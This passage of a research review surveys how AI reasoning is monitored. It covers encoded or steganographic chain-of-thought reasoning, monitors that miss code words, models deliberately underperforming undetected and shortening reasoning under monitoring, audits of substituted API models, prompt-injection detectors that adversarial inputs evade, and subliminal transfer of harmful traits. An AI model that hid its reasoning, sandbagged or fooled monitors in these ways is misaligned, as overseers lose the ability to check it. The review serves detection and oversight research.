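To test whether the successful models relied on their hidden records, Schulz and colleagues changed one recorded value and let the model continue. On the packing puzzle, the error carried through to 84% of later values in one model and 71% in another. After fine-tuning on running sums, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ignored an error in the first position but carried forward errors in the fifth position or later. This suggests it can work out about three or four steps internally and needs the record after that. The unsuccessful models began to guess at about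 the same point.

Fine-tuning on the same sums had a different effect on Nemotron-3-Super, which returned to the correct values more often (43%) than it followed the error (28%). It had learned to write an accurate hidden record without relying on it much.

A gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than a test of this kind. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reported some success when models had to hide their reasoning. In one test, GPT-4.5 was right 75.6% of the time when told to keep a hidden record and 72.1% when not. Schulz and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of similar ability. Qwen3-235B gained 12.1 percentage points and GPT-5-nano gained 8.5, while the other five gained nothing or did worse.

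However, the encoding instructions also explained the hidden task more fully. When Schulz and colleagues added the same explanation to the ordinary prompt and ran a larger test, the gains fell to 5.3 and 3.7 points. The answers contained no usable record of the calculation, so a detector trained on them as examples of encoded reasoning would have learned to recognise something else.

### Evidence from other tasks

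Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, reached a similar conclusion by prompting alone. Karpov asked five Claude and GPT models to solve arithmetic problems, equations or mazes while answering an unrelated question, and to write their working in a simple letter code. Karpov chose problems that each model could usually solve with ordinary written reasoning but not without it.

An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote 400 full stops first. Writing full stops gives a model extra processing but nowhere to record results. No combination of model and problem type had a success rate above 11%, and most had no successes. Claude Opus 4.6 never covertly solved a problem that it had failed with full stops, but it solved 128 problems with full stops that it did not solve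 with the code.

Hiding supplied digits was much easier. Claude Opus 4.5 encoded 92% of the numbers correctly in sequences of four digits, but only 12% in sequences of 50. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rarely detected the hidden numbers. Karpov didn't fine-tune any models, so these results don't conflict with the successes Schulz and colleagues had with training.

Encoded reasoning has been easy to teach partly because the tests are simple. Tracking a ball with five code words is much simpler than planning a complicated action in code. Karpov cites a study by Guo and colleagues that tested ten models on 28 ciphers and found that they could reason accurately only in trivial ones.

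Models can also develop encoded reasoning without being taught a code. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that learned to avoid penalised words while still reasoning in its text. It could also avoid words that the training had not penalised. The researchers call this steganographic, although the text wasn't disguised as being about something else.

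Skaf and colleagues also checked that the model needed the text. On a coin-tracking puzzle, they inserted a line containing a fixed symbol at the start of the model's working, and accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing. Inserting the same line without the symbol made no difference. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an account of related work, explains that the result was hard to obtain. Training often failed, either because the model never discovered a useful code or because it found another way to satisfy the monitor.

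Companies can apply this kind of pressure by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded the chains of thought of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

### What the language-model monitor noticed

GPT-5-mini's ratings depended heavily on what it had to look for. Schulz and colleagues usually asked whether any part of an answer failed to serve the task. For one experiment, they asked only whether the text was performing a particular calculation, and told the monitor not to flag text for merely being odd. They tried both instructions on the same collection of answers:

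| Answer | Looking for anything irrelevant | Looking for one calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Some words in bold | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Digits added at the start | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Code words added at the start | 9.9 | 1.1 |

A monitor set to flag irrelevant material easily detected the code words, but one set to flag a specific activity almost always missed them. A company that uses its semantic monitor to check only for specific activities, such as fraud or sabotage, may therefore miss encoded reasoning that the same monitor could easily have detected.

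Mentioning hidden information in the instructions may help detect subtler codes. With the general question, 91% of answers with words in bold received a rating of 3 or less, which the researchers counted as inconspicuous. With a question that gave hidden information as an example, 64% of answers using a related scheme were rated that low. But those were different answers with more kinds of formatting, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole difference.

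### Which structural features might respond

Neither Schulz and colleagues nor Karpov ran a structural monitor on these texts. Skaf and colleagues used a very narrow structural monitor, a string-matching program, which the model learned to avoid. Any estimate of how well a better one would work therefore rests mostly on inference.

Code words should be the easiest case to detect. A line that only repeats the same five words has no function words and very little lexical diversity. A record of 100 moves would contain at most five distinct words, whereas 100 words of English prose usually contain well over 50.

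Surprisal may be less reliable than it seems. Suppose a code uses five words, each with a probability of one in 100,000 when it first appears (16.6 bits of surprisal). Once a scoring model has learned the pattern, it might give each word a probability of one in five (2.3 bits). The average would then be about 9.5 bits per word over ten moves but only 3 over 100. A long stretch of code could therefore look more normal than a short one by this measure, even though its vocabulary is more repetitive.

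A script should also be able to detect formatting codes if the model rarely uses the same formatting in its ordinary output. It could count isolated bold words in the middle of sentences, just as it could count double spaces. The false-positive rate would depend on how often such formatting appears in the model's ordinary output, which the monitor ratings don't show.

The packing puzzle has no odd words or formatting. Suppose a model normally includes item A in 70% of its selections. Across 24 selections, item A should appear 16.8 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the selections instead record random keep-or-flip instructions, they behave like coin tosses, and item A appears 12 times on average. One such answer would be weak evidence, but the total over ten answers would typically be nearly seven standard deviations below the expected total. If the model normally includes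 item A half the time, the count cannot distinguish the two cases.

Running the same prompt again might help in that case, because a record of the same calculation would repeat, while arbitrary choices should vary between runs. Two independent series of 24 coin tosses match exactly about once in 17 million times. An operator would still need clean answers for comparison, because models often repeat choices that are supposed to be random. Schulz and colleagues didn't try repeating prompts, but they recommend watching for similar choices by AI agents, such as the variable names they pick when programming.

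The main obstacle for ordinary chains of thought is getting clean examples, because Anwar and colleagues consider a reliable reference distribution unattainable. Their steganographic gap does not need one, but it measures what readers can do with a text rather than the text's form.

### Odd words in real reasoning

Strange vocabulary also appears without an experiment designed to produce it. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has read many chains of thought that companies such as OpenAI don't publish. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a podcast interview, reports that Schoen found words including "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" became much more frequent during training. These words closely match the ones Schulz and colleagues borrowed from o3's reasoning for their code.

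Schoen estimated that the words had roughly their normal English meaning about a third of the time and were too vague to interpret the rest of the time. A phrase such as "disclaimer illusions" could appear in the middle of a maths problem, unconnected to the surrounding text. Other odd words had a fairly clear use. "Craft", for example, tended to mark where the model went from working on a problem to writing its answer.

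According to Schoen, shorthand can develop in a chain of thought as it does in private notes, because training doesn't push the model toward standard English there and the model has plenty of room for words that do nothing. This explanation doesn't involve a code. A word could also spread because it appeared in many successful attempts, even if it didn't contribute to them.

A structural monitor could easily detect that "marinade" had become a hundred times as frequent, but that would show only a change in vocabulary, as when OpenAI's models began to mention goblins. If the model uses these words habitually, they will also appear in most harmless traces, so flagging every trace that contains them would be useless.

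To show that odd words encode something, researchers have to test whether the model depends on them. They can replace the words, as Skaf and colleagues did with their symbols, and see whether the answers change. Paraphrasing a whole trace is a broader version of this test. Karpov cites two paraphrasing experiments, one on a model with 175 billion parameters and one on Claude 3.7, and neither found signs of encoded reasoning. Both are weak evidence about newer models. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, since a model can depend on an odd word just because it uses it as a synonym for an ordinary one.

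### Comparing readers, word counts and probes

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, as a semantic monitor, with three types of probe on nine tasks. Each task involved inferring something about a model from its chain of thought or from a conversation, and the probes used the model's activations. None of the tasks concerned encoded reasoning, and most of the texts were ordinary English written by Qwen3-32B.

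The researchers also tested a classifier based on TF-IDF, a standard way of weighting word counts. In its simplest form, the weight of a word in a text is

$$w = f \times \log\frac{N}{n}$$

where $f$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word. If every text contains "the", its weight is zero. A word such as "chromosome" gets a high weight when it appears in only a few texts. TF-IDF therefore favours content words, the opposite of what stylometry usually does. The classifier ignores word order and doesn't interpret sentences, but it can still recognise a topic, so its results don't show what a purely structural monitor could achieve.

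For most tasks, the score was the share of positive cases caught multiplied by the share of negative cases cleared. A monitor that caught 80% of positives and cleared 70% of negatives would score 0.56, and coin tosses would score 0.25. The researchers tested every method on familiar material and on material from a different source.

The simpler methods did best at predicting whether Qwen would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on maths puzzles even after training on other subjects, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on the main score. In one version, GPT-5.2 predicted that the reasoning would stop in 97% of cases, but it stopped in only 50%. GPT-5.2 therefore correctly identified at most 6% of the cases in which the reasoning continued past 100 tokens. This suggests a badly set threshold as well as missing information. When GPT-5.2 gave a score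 instead of a yes or no, its AUROC on familiar material was 0.60 to 0.62, so it ranked the traces slightly better than chance.

In another task, the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, which was always correct. The monitors had to work out whether the model had followed the professor or would have reached the answer anyway.

| Monitor | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
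|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 was clearly best on familiar questions, and the attention probe, which weighs activations from across the trace, was best on unfamiliar ones. Word counts lost more accuracy than the probe gained. In a similar test of whether a model was agreeing with a user's opinion, word counts kept more of their accuracy on new material than the other methods did, so their weakness on the professor task isn't general.

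A much simpler measurement also worked well on the user-opinion task. The researchers interrupted the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the entropy of its answer probabilities. A classifier using only this entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar material. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the task, because a monitor could succeed by detecting uncertainty instead of deference to the user. An operator might still find the measurement useful, as long as it isn't taken as direct evidence of deference.

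The best probe or word-count classifier beat the best version of GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. GPT-5.2 did better at recognising unusually long or short traces, probably because it could estimate how much reasoning a question needed. No method did well at identifying answers that the model rarely gives. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, which presents five of the tasks, concludes that methods trained for a particular task can perform well, while general-purpose monitors struggle with new material.

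Probes and word counts had one advantage over GPT-5.2 in these comparisons. They learned from labelled examples, often thousands, while GPT-5.2 received a description and at most a few examples. Nobody has thousands of labelled examples of real encoded reasoning. GPT-5.2 is also about a year old, and the researchers don't rule out that a better prompt or model would solve the tasks.

### Private reasoning and visible reasoning

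The experiments by Schulz and colleagues and by Karpov examined reasoning in visible answers, but companies mainly want to monitor the private chain of thought. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the two in six models. Private and visible reasoning differed in how much the models talked to themselves, checked their work, backtracked, announced the structure of the text and discussed how to phrase the response. For some models, one or two of these features distinguished private from visible reasoning with more than 90% accuracy.

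Some of the differences are structural, such as the number of headings or of phrases like "wait" and "let me check", which a program could count without interpreting the argument. Recognising that a model has abandoned one approach for another requires more understanding. Classifiers trained on other companies' models worked poorly on Claude models, so an operator couldn't safely use one baseline for every model, or use visible answers as the baseline for private reasoning.

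Models that had been told about monitoring also concealed their intentions more successfully in visible reasoning than in private reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to underperform deliberately without being caught, it succeeded 47% of the time with visible reasoning and 8% with private reasoning. Results from visible answers may therefore overstate how well a model could hide reasoning in its private chain of thought.

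### Detecting steps that are missing

A model can also leave reasoning out of the text and do it internally. This may leave a gap in the text, but no encoded message to find. Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tested whether a smaller model could detect such gaps. They collected chains of thought from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on programming problems, some of which required a hidden backdoor, and simulated missing reasoning by deleting sentences.

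One detector used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a trace's tokens were to QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model. Traces that openly planned a backdoor had about 20% higher perplexity on average than honest ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. When the researchers removed the passages about the backdoor, perplexity separated the edited traces from honest ones little better than guessing.

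The other detector had QwQ-32B predict each next sentence and Claude judge whether the prediction had the right meaning. It reached an AUROC of 0.925 on the same edited traces. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a structural and a semantic method on nearly the same problem, and the semantic method performed clearly better. It also needed much more computation, because one model had to write a prediction for every sentence and another had to judge it.

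Both detectors probably had an easier task than they would in practice. Deleting sentences leaves abrupt jumps, but a model that deliberately omitted something could write a smooth transition. One reader of the work suggested a more realistic test using problems that a model can partly solve internally and has a reason not to discuss.

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues compared a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt with its behaviour when told to reason in writing and when told not to. A positive score meant that the neutral behaviour was closer to written reasoning. Qwen3-4B Instruct scored between 1.79 and 2.38, which they interpret as evidence of hidden reasoning. The reasoning version of the model scored 0.33 to 0.60, but it still wrote about 575 tokens of reasoning when told to write none, which confounds the comparison. The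 method describes a model's general behaviour and doesn't identify individual traces with missing steps.

### Can models control their reasoning text?

To hide its reasoning, a model would need some control over what it writes while reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that this control was weak. Researchers gave 13 models problems along with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding a certain word. The leading models followed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the instructions. In an example from the accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time when told to work on problems such as a genetics question without mentioning "chromosome".

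Larger models had somewhat more control, and telling a model that someone was monitoring it increased control slightly. Longer reasoning reduced control, as one would expect if a model can slip at any point. For example, a model with a 95% chance of avoiding a word in each 1,000-word stretch would have a 21% chance of avoiding it for 30,000 words, if the stretches are independent.

The evidence on reinforcement learning has become less reassuring. In the March study, one small model's control fell more than tenfold during training on maths. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the training rewards, so the March result does not hold in general. OpenAI now expects chains of thought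 to become harder to monitor as models improve.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar trend on 2 December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases the same conclusion on pre-release tests of models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do it without being told to.

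Better control weakens one reason to think that models can't reason steganographically. It doesn't by itself show that they can, because leaving out a word is much easier than replacing it with a working code.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes a substantial fall in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to a passage Gizmodo quotes from the same documentation, the model may shorten its chain of thought disproportionately when a monitor is present. An operator could look for this without reading the traces, by comparing their length with and without a visible monitor. Length alone would be an unreliable signal, though, because a capable model may also write less when it needs fewer steps.

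In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. No earlier model in the tests had got beyond problems of about six minutes. A monitor that examines only the text, whether for meaning or for word counts, cannot detect reasoning steps that the model never writes down.

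## Detecting that a model's behaviour has changed

A model's behaviour can change without any single answer looking wrong. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2025. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found the bugs, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The behaviour of Grok, the chatbot on X, changed three times because someone altered its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

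Comparing recent outputs with older ones can reveal that a model has changed. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the change is harmful and what caused it.

### Comparing two batches of answers

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers used to contain markdown headers and 26% do now. A two-sample test calculates how often a gap at least this large would appear by chance if the model hadn't changed. With 100 answers from each period, the standard error of the gap is about six percentage points, so a six-point rise would be unremarkable. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (the test's power) at a significance level of 5%, the operator needs

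$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times(0.16+0.19)}{0.06^2} \approx 770$$

answers from each period. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. A rise half as large would require nearly four times as many answers.

Both batches have to come from the same kinds of request, which an operator can ensure by sending a fixed set of prompts each time.

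Many features have no simple formula like this one, but a permutation test works for almost any of them. A program mixes the two batches, splits them at random into two groups and measures the gap between the groups, then repeats this thousands of times. If 1% of the random splits produce a gap at least as large as the one between the original batches, the p-value is 0.01.

Testing many features increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent features and a 5% significance level for each, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Dividing the significance level by 20 lowers that chance to about 5%, but detecting the same rise in headers then takes about 1,460 answers per period instead of 770.

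In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) applied a test of this kind to linguistic features and to psycholinguistic ones, which relate word choice to psychological states. The test could distinguish between language models, including Meta's Llama 3 70B and five OpenAI models. A similar test could use Burrows' Delta to measure distance, provided both batches contain enough text.

### A fixed list of 24 features

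*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, May 2026) measures style with 24 fixed features. A program counts items such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases like "delve into" by matching exact strings or simple patterns. Mahapatra compared 1,000 outputs from each model with a large sample of human writing, not with the model's earlier outputs.

The 13 existing models differed from the human rate by more than 10% on an average of 19.9 features. Headers were on average about 169 times as frequent as in the human sample, while semicolons were 3% as frequent. Some of the difference reflects what people ask models to write, since the human sample contained many kinds of document and the models mostly wrote explanations.

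Four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions, come closer to a before-and-after test. Mahapatra found no significant difference within any pair and concluded that this training doesn't make the stylistic divergence worse.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. For OLMo-1B, the average feature rose from 8 to 105 times its human frequency, yet the p-value was 0.26. Headers alone account for more than 80% of the higher average. When one feature dominates like this, a significance test on the average can miss even a very large change. The markdown results of Sun and colleagues also suggest that this training makes formatting more distinctive. An operator using a fixed list would do better to test each feature separately and correct for the number of tests.

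### Comparing whole outputs

A list of features will miss any change that none of them measures. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole outputs in pairs instead. It needs a kernel, which is a function $k$ that scores how similar two outputs are. If $x$ and $x'$ come from the old batch and $y$ and $y'$ from the new one, then

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

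where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all such pairs. If the model hasn't changed, outputs are as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is close to zero.

In the header example, the kernel is 1 if both answers have headers or both lack them, and 0 otherwise. Two old answers match with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, two new ones with probability 0.615, and an old and a new one with probability 0.644. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.615 − 2 × 0.644, or about 0.007. The sum of the squared differences between the old and new frequencies is the same (0.06² + 0.06²). *AgentProv* (2026) uses an exact-match kernel like this to compare which tools a model chooses.

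Exact matching doesn't work for longer texts, because two sampled answers are almost never identical. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "The train leaves at noon" and "The train leaves at dawn" match at four positions out of five.

The test used 25 passages from Wikipedia and an average of ten model-written continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been watermarked or quantised (stored with less precise numbers to save memory). It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code, so a test doesn't have to cover the subject of the training to detect its effects. It could almost always tell different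 models apart, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one provider's version of a model that customers can send requests to. Eleven produced output distributions that differed from those of the Llama models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but checking every hour would still be expensive.

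### Checking a single token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, greatly reduced this cost by comparing probabilities instead of text. They send the prompt "x", request one token and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the servers process different users' requests together. The method therefore averages each candidate's log probability over several requests and uses a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods.

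The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models. Some of these versions had gone through only one step of fine-tuning. The costs below are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test by Gao and colleagues | 0.67 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The MMD test scored low partly because the benchmark contains many changes far too small for a customer to notice. The main drawback of tracking log probabilities is that most providers don't supply them. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, did.

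Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The alarm threshold was strict, requiring a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Without confirmation, the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown.

The 2026 method works without log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied for first place. A model divides its scores by a setting called temperature before applying softmax, and this controls how random its choices are. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and fine-tuning raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the change would take hundreds of thousands of answers. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability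 rises to 99.995%, so the model almost stops producing the other token.

To find such prompts, the researchers sent short random ones three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced different answers. They found at least one on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. A check then collects three answers to each of five prompts. An unchanged model with two equally likely tokens would give three identical answers to a prompt a quarter of the time, so identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. But it would do this on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks. In tests on nine small models, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87.

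Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. According to a public changelog, one change occurred because the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes may reflect a similar replacement.

### When only some answers come from another model

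A provider could save money by sending a fraction of its customers' requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe an audit for this that scores every answer with a copy of the advertised model. For each answer, it calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's options at that point and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprisal. If the surprisals in an answer add up to 190 bits, the entropies add up to 150 bits and the standard deviation of the total surprisal is 10 bits, then $z$ is 4, which would be very rare if the advertised model had written the answer.

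Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, often without documenting them. These settings usually shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The audit therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers with a $z$ above 3. An endpoint fails if this count is higher than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

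The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected a provider that sent 10% of them to another model. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and longer ones up to 400.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
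| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that the researchers classified as honest. In the same short-answer tests, two earlier methods, one of them adapted from Gao and colleagues, never detected the main substitutes at this false-positive rate.

The audit is weakest when the substitute is the previous release of the same model. When the developer served that release, the audit almost never detected it in longer answers, even with 400 requests, a quarter of which went to the substitute. The audit could usually detect the same release from another provider, so detecting one substitute doesn't guarantee detecting the same model with different settings.

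*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers could also take active countermeasures against detection. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes audits that rely only on output behaviour or style as having limited robustness against realistic model substitution.

### Whether the change is harmful

The size of a statistical change does not reliably indicate how serious it is. Gao and colleagues measured the statistical distance (MMD) between pairs of Llama endpoints and compared it with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The distance explained about 39% of the variation in that difference. Some pairs were far apart despite having similar accuracy, often because both endpoints did badly but made different mistakes.

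To test for harm, someone has to decide what counts as harm and measure it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) does this for toxicity and translation quality. The test detected changes using hundreds of prompts, and an operator can set a tolerance so that it ignores changes too small to matter. But both measurements require evaluating what the answers say, which a structural monitor doesn't do.

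Judging a model's answers can also miss a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. An AI judge then rated their answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's answers got worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, behaved no worse than a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%.

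The training had still affected Qwen. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, its answers worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice in the training data rose. Its activations along directions associated with particular traits had shifted just as steadily while its answers still looked normal. An operator with access to activations could have noticed the change earlier, but couldn't have told from the activations alone whether it would affect users, because that depended on whether the operator left reasoning on.

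### What caused the change

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two causes of changed behaviour that a customer can easily confuse. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name.

Outputs alone often can't show whether a provider has changed the model or only how it runs the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that, as intended, flagged a different base model in 78% of tests and a small change in temperature in only 8%. However, it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model had switched between minimum and high reasoning effort. Similarly, a provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed the audit by Mei and colleagues 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on longer ones.

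Log-probability tracking doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software either. Chauvin and colleagues detected one change that affected the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it converts tokens into text. For the Mistral model, the changelog gave the cause.

### A change of style within one document

Injected instructions can change a model's behaviour for a single request, so comparing its behaviour from month to month may not catch them. A sudden change of style in the document the model receives is one possible sign of an injection. If a formal business report contains two sentences in a different style, someone else may have inserted them.

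Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested a style detector based on this idea. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of injections a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Adding the style detector to an existing system raised the system's F1 score by 0.11 on a synthetic set of documents, and the style detector alone scored 1 on the synthetic benchmark.

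That success didn't carry over to documents that weren't used to design the detector. Munirathinam used a language model to generate 50 such business documents, 30 of them with injected instructions. The style detector alone caught none of the 30. A combined system that also matched known attack patterns caught 22 and wrongly flagged two of the 20 clean documents. In a separate test, inputs designed to evade the style detector reduced its detection rate from 100% to 0%.

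The synthetic documents probably contained sharper breaks in style than the new ones. Normal documents also contain such breaks, for example when an email quotes an earlier message or a report includes a contract clause. Munirathinam's measurements are therefore no evidence that a style break alone reliably indicates injected instructions.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a harder case, because the training data can seem unrelated to the behaviour it changes. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then responds to unrelated prompts, often by continuing a list of numbers. The researchers remove any response that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student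 starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training. Cloud and colleagues also showed that a teacher with broadly harmful behaviour could pass it on through numbers, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

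Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could have the same effect if their meaning stayed fixed. They told a version of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. In another version of the experiment, the original sentences insulted the animal. The table shows how much more often the teacher's students named the animal than students of a teacher that hadn't been told to love it.

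| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, but for those two, the meaning of the data would have completely misled a reader. For example, the student model learned to like dolphins from sentences that called them vicious bullies.

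The researchers also looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher used more often than the neutral one. "Wave" appeared five times in its paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, and each use fitted its context. Among 10,000 paraphrases, a difference of four means very little. But the researchers didn't run a statistical test, and a search for individual words could miss small changes in how often many common words appear.

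### Is there any meaning in the signal?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tests whether a teacher model passes a trait to a student through meaningful associations. For example, a cat-loving teacher might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the signal, random damage to the model should weaken it. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B.

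This suggests that the signal depends largely on accidental connections inside the model, which teacher and student share because they started as the same model. But Hadley and Gultepe tried only one way of adding noise, on two small models, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that such connections drive the effect in unaltered models.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher that loved emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". Traits that changed the probabilities of the teacher's numbers in similar ways also tended to transfer to one another. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.63 when students of one Qwen model were trained on two-digit numbers. This suggests that preferences for similar colours affect the numbers in similar ways, even though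 the numbers may contain no readable reference to a colour.

### Has a structural test found the signal?

Tests that classify one number sequence at a time have performed poorly. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing, when separating sequences by a teacher with a trait from clean ones. The signal could still be detectable across a whole dataset. If the classifier's scores follow normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.53 corresponds to a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation between the two averages. With 10,000 sequences in each dataset, that gap would be about 7.5 standard errors. This calculation assumes that the small difference is real and that clean sequences from the same model are available.

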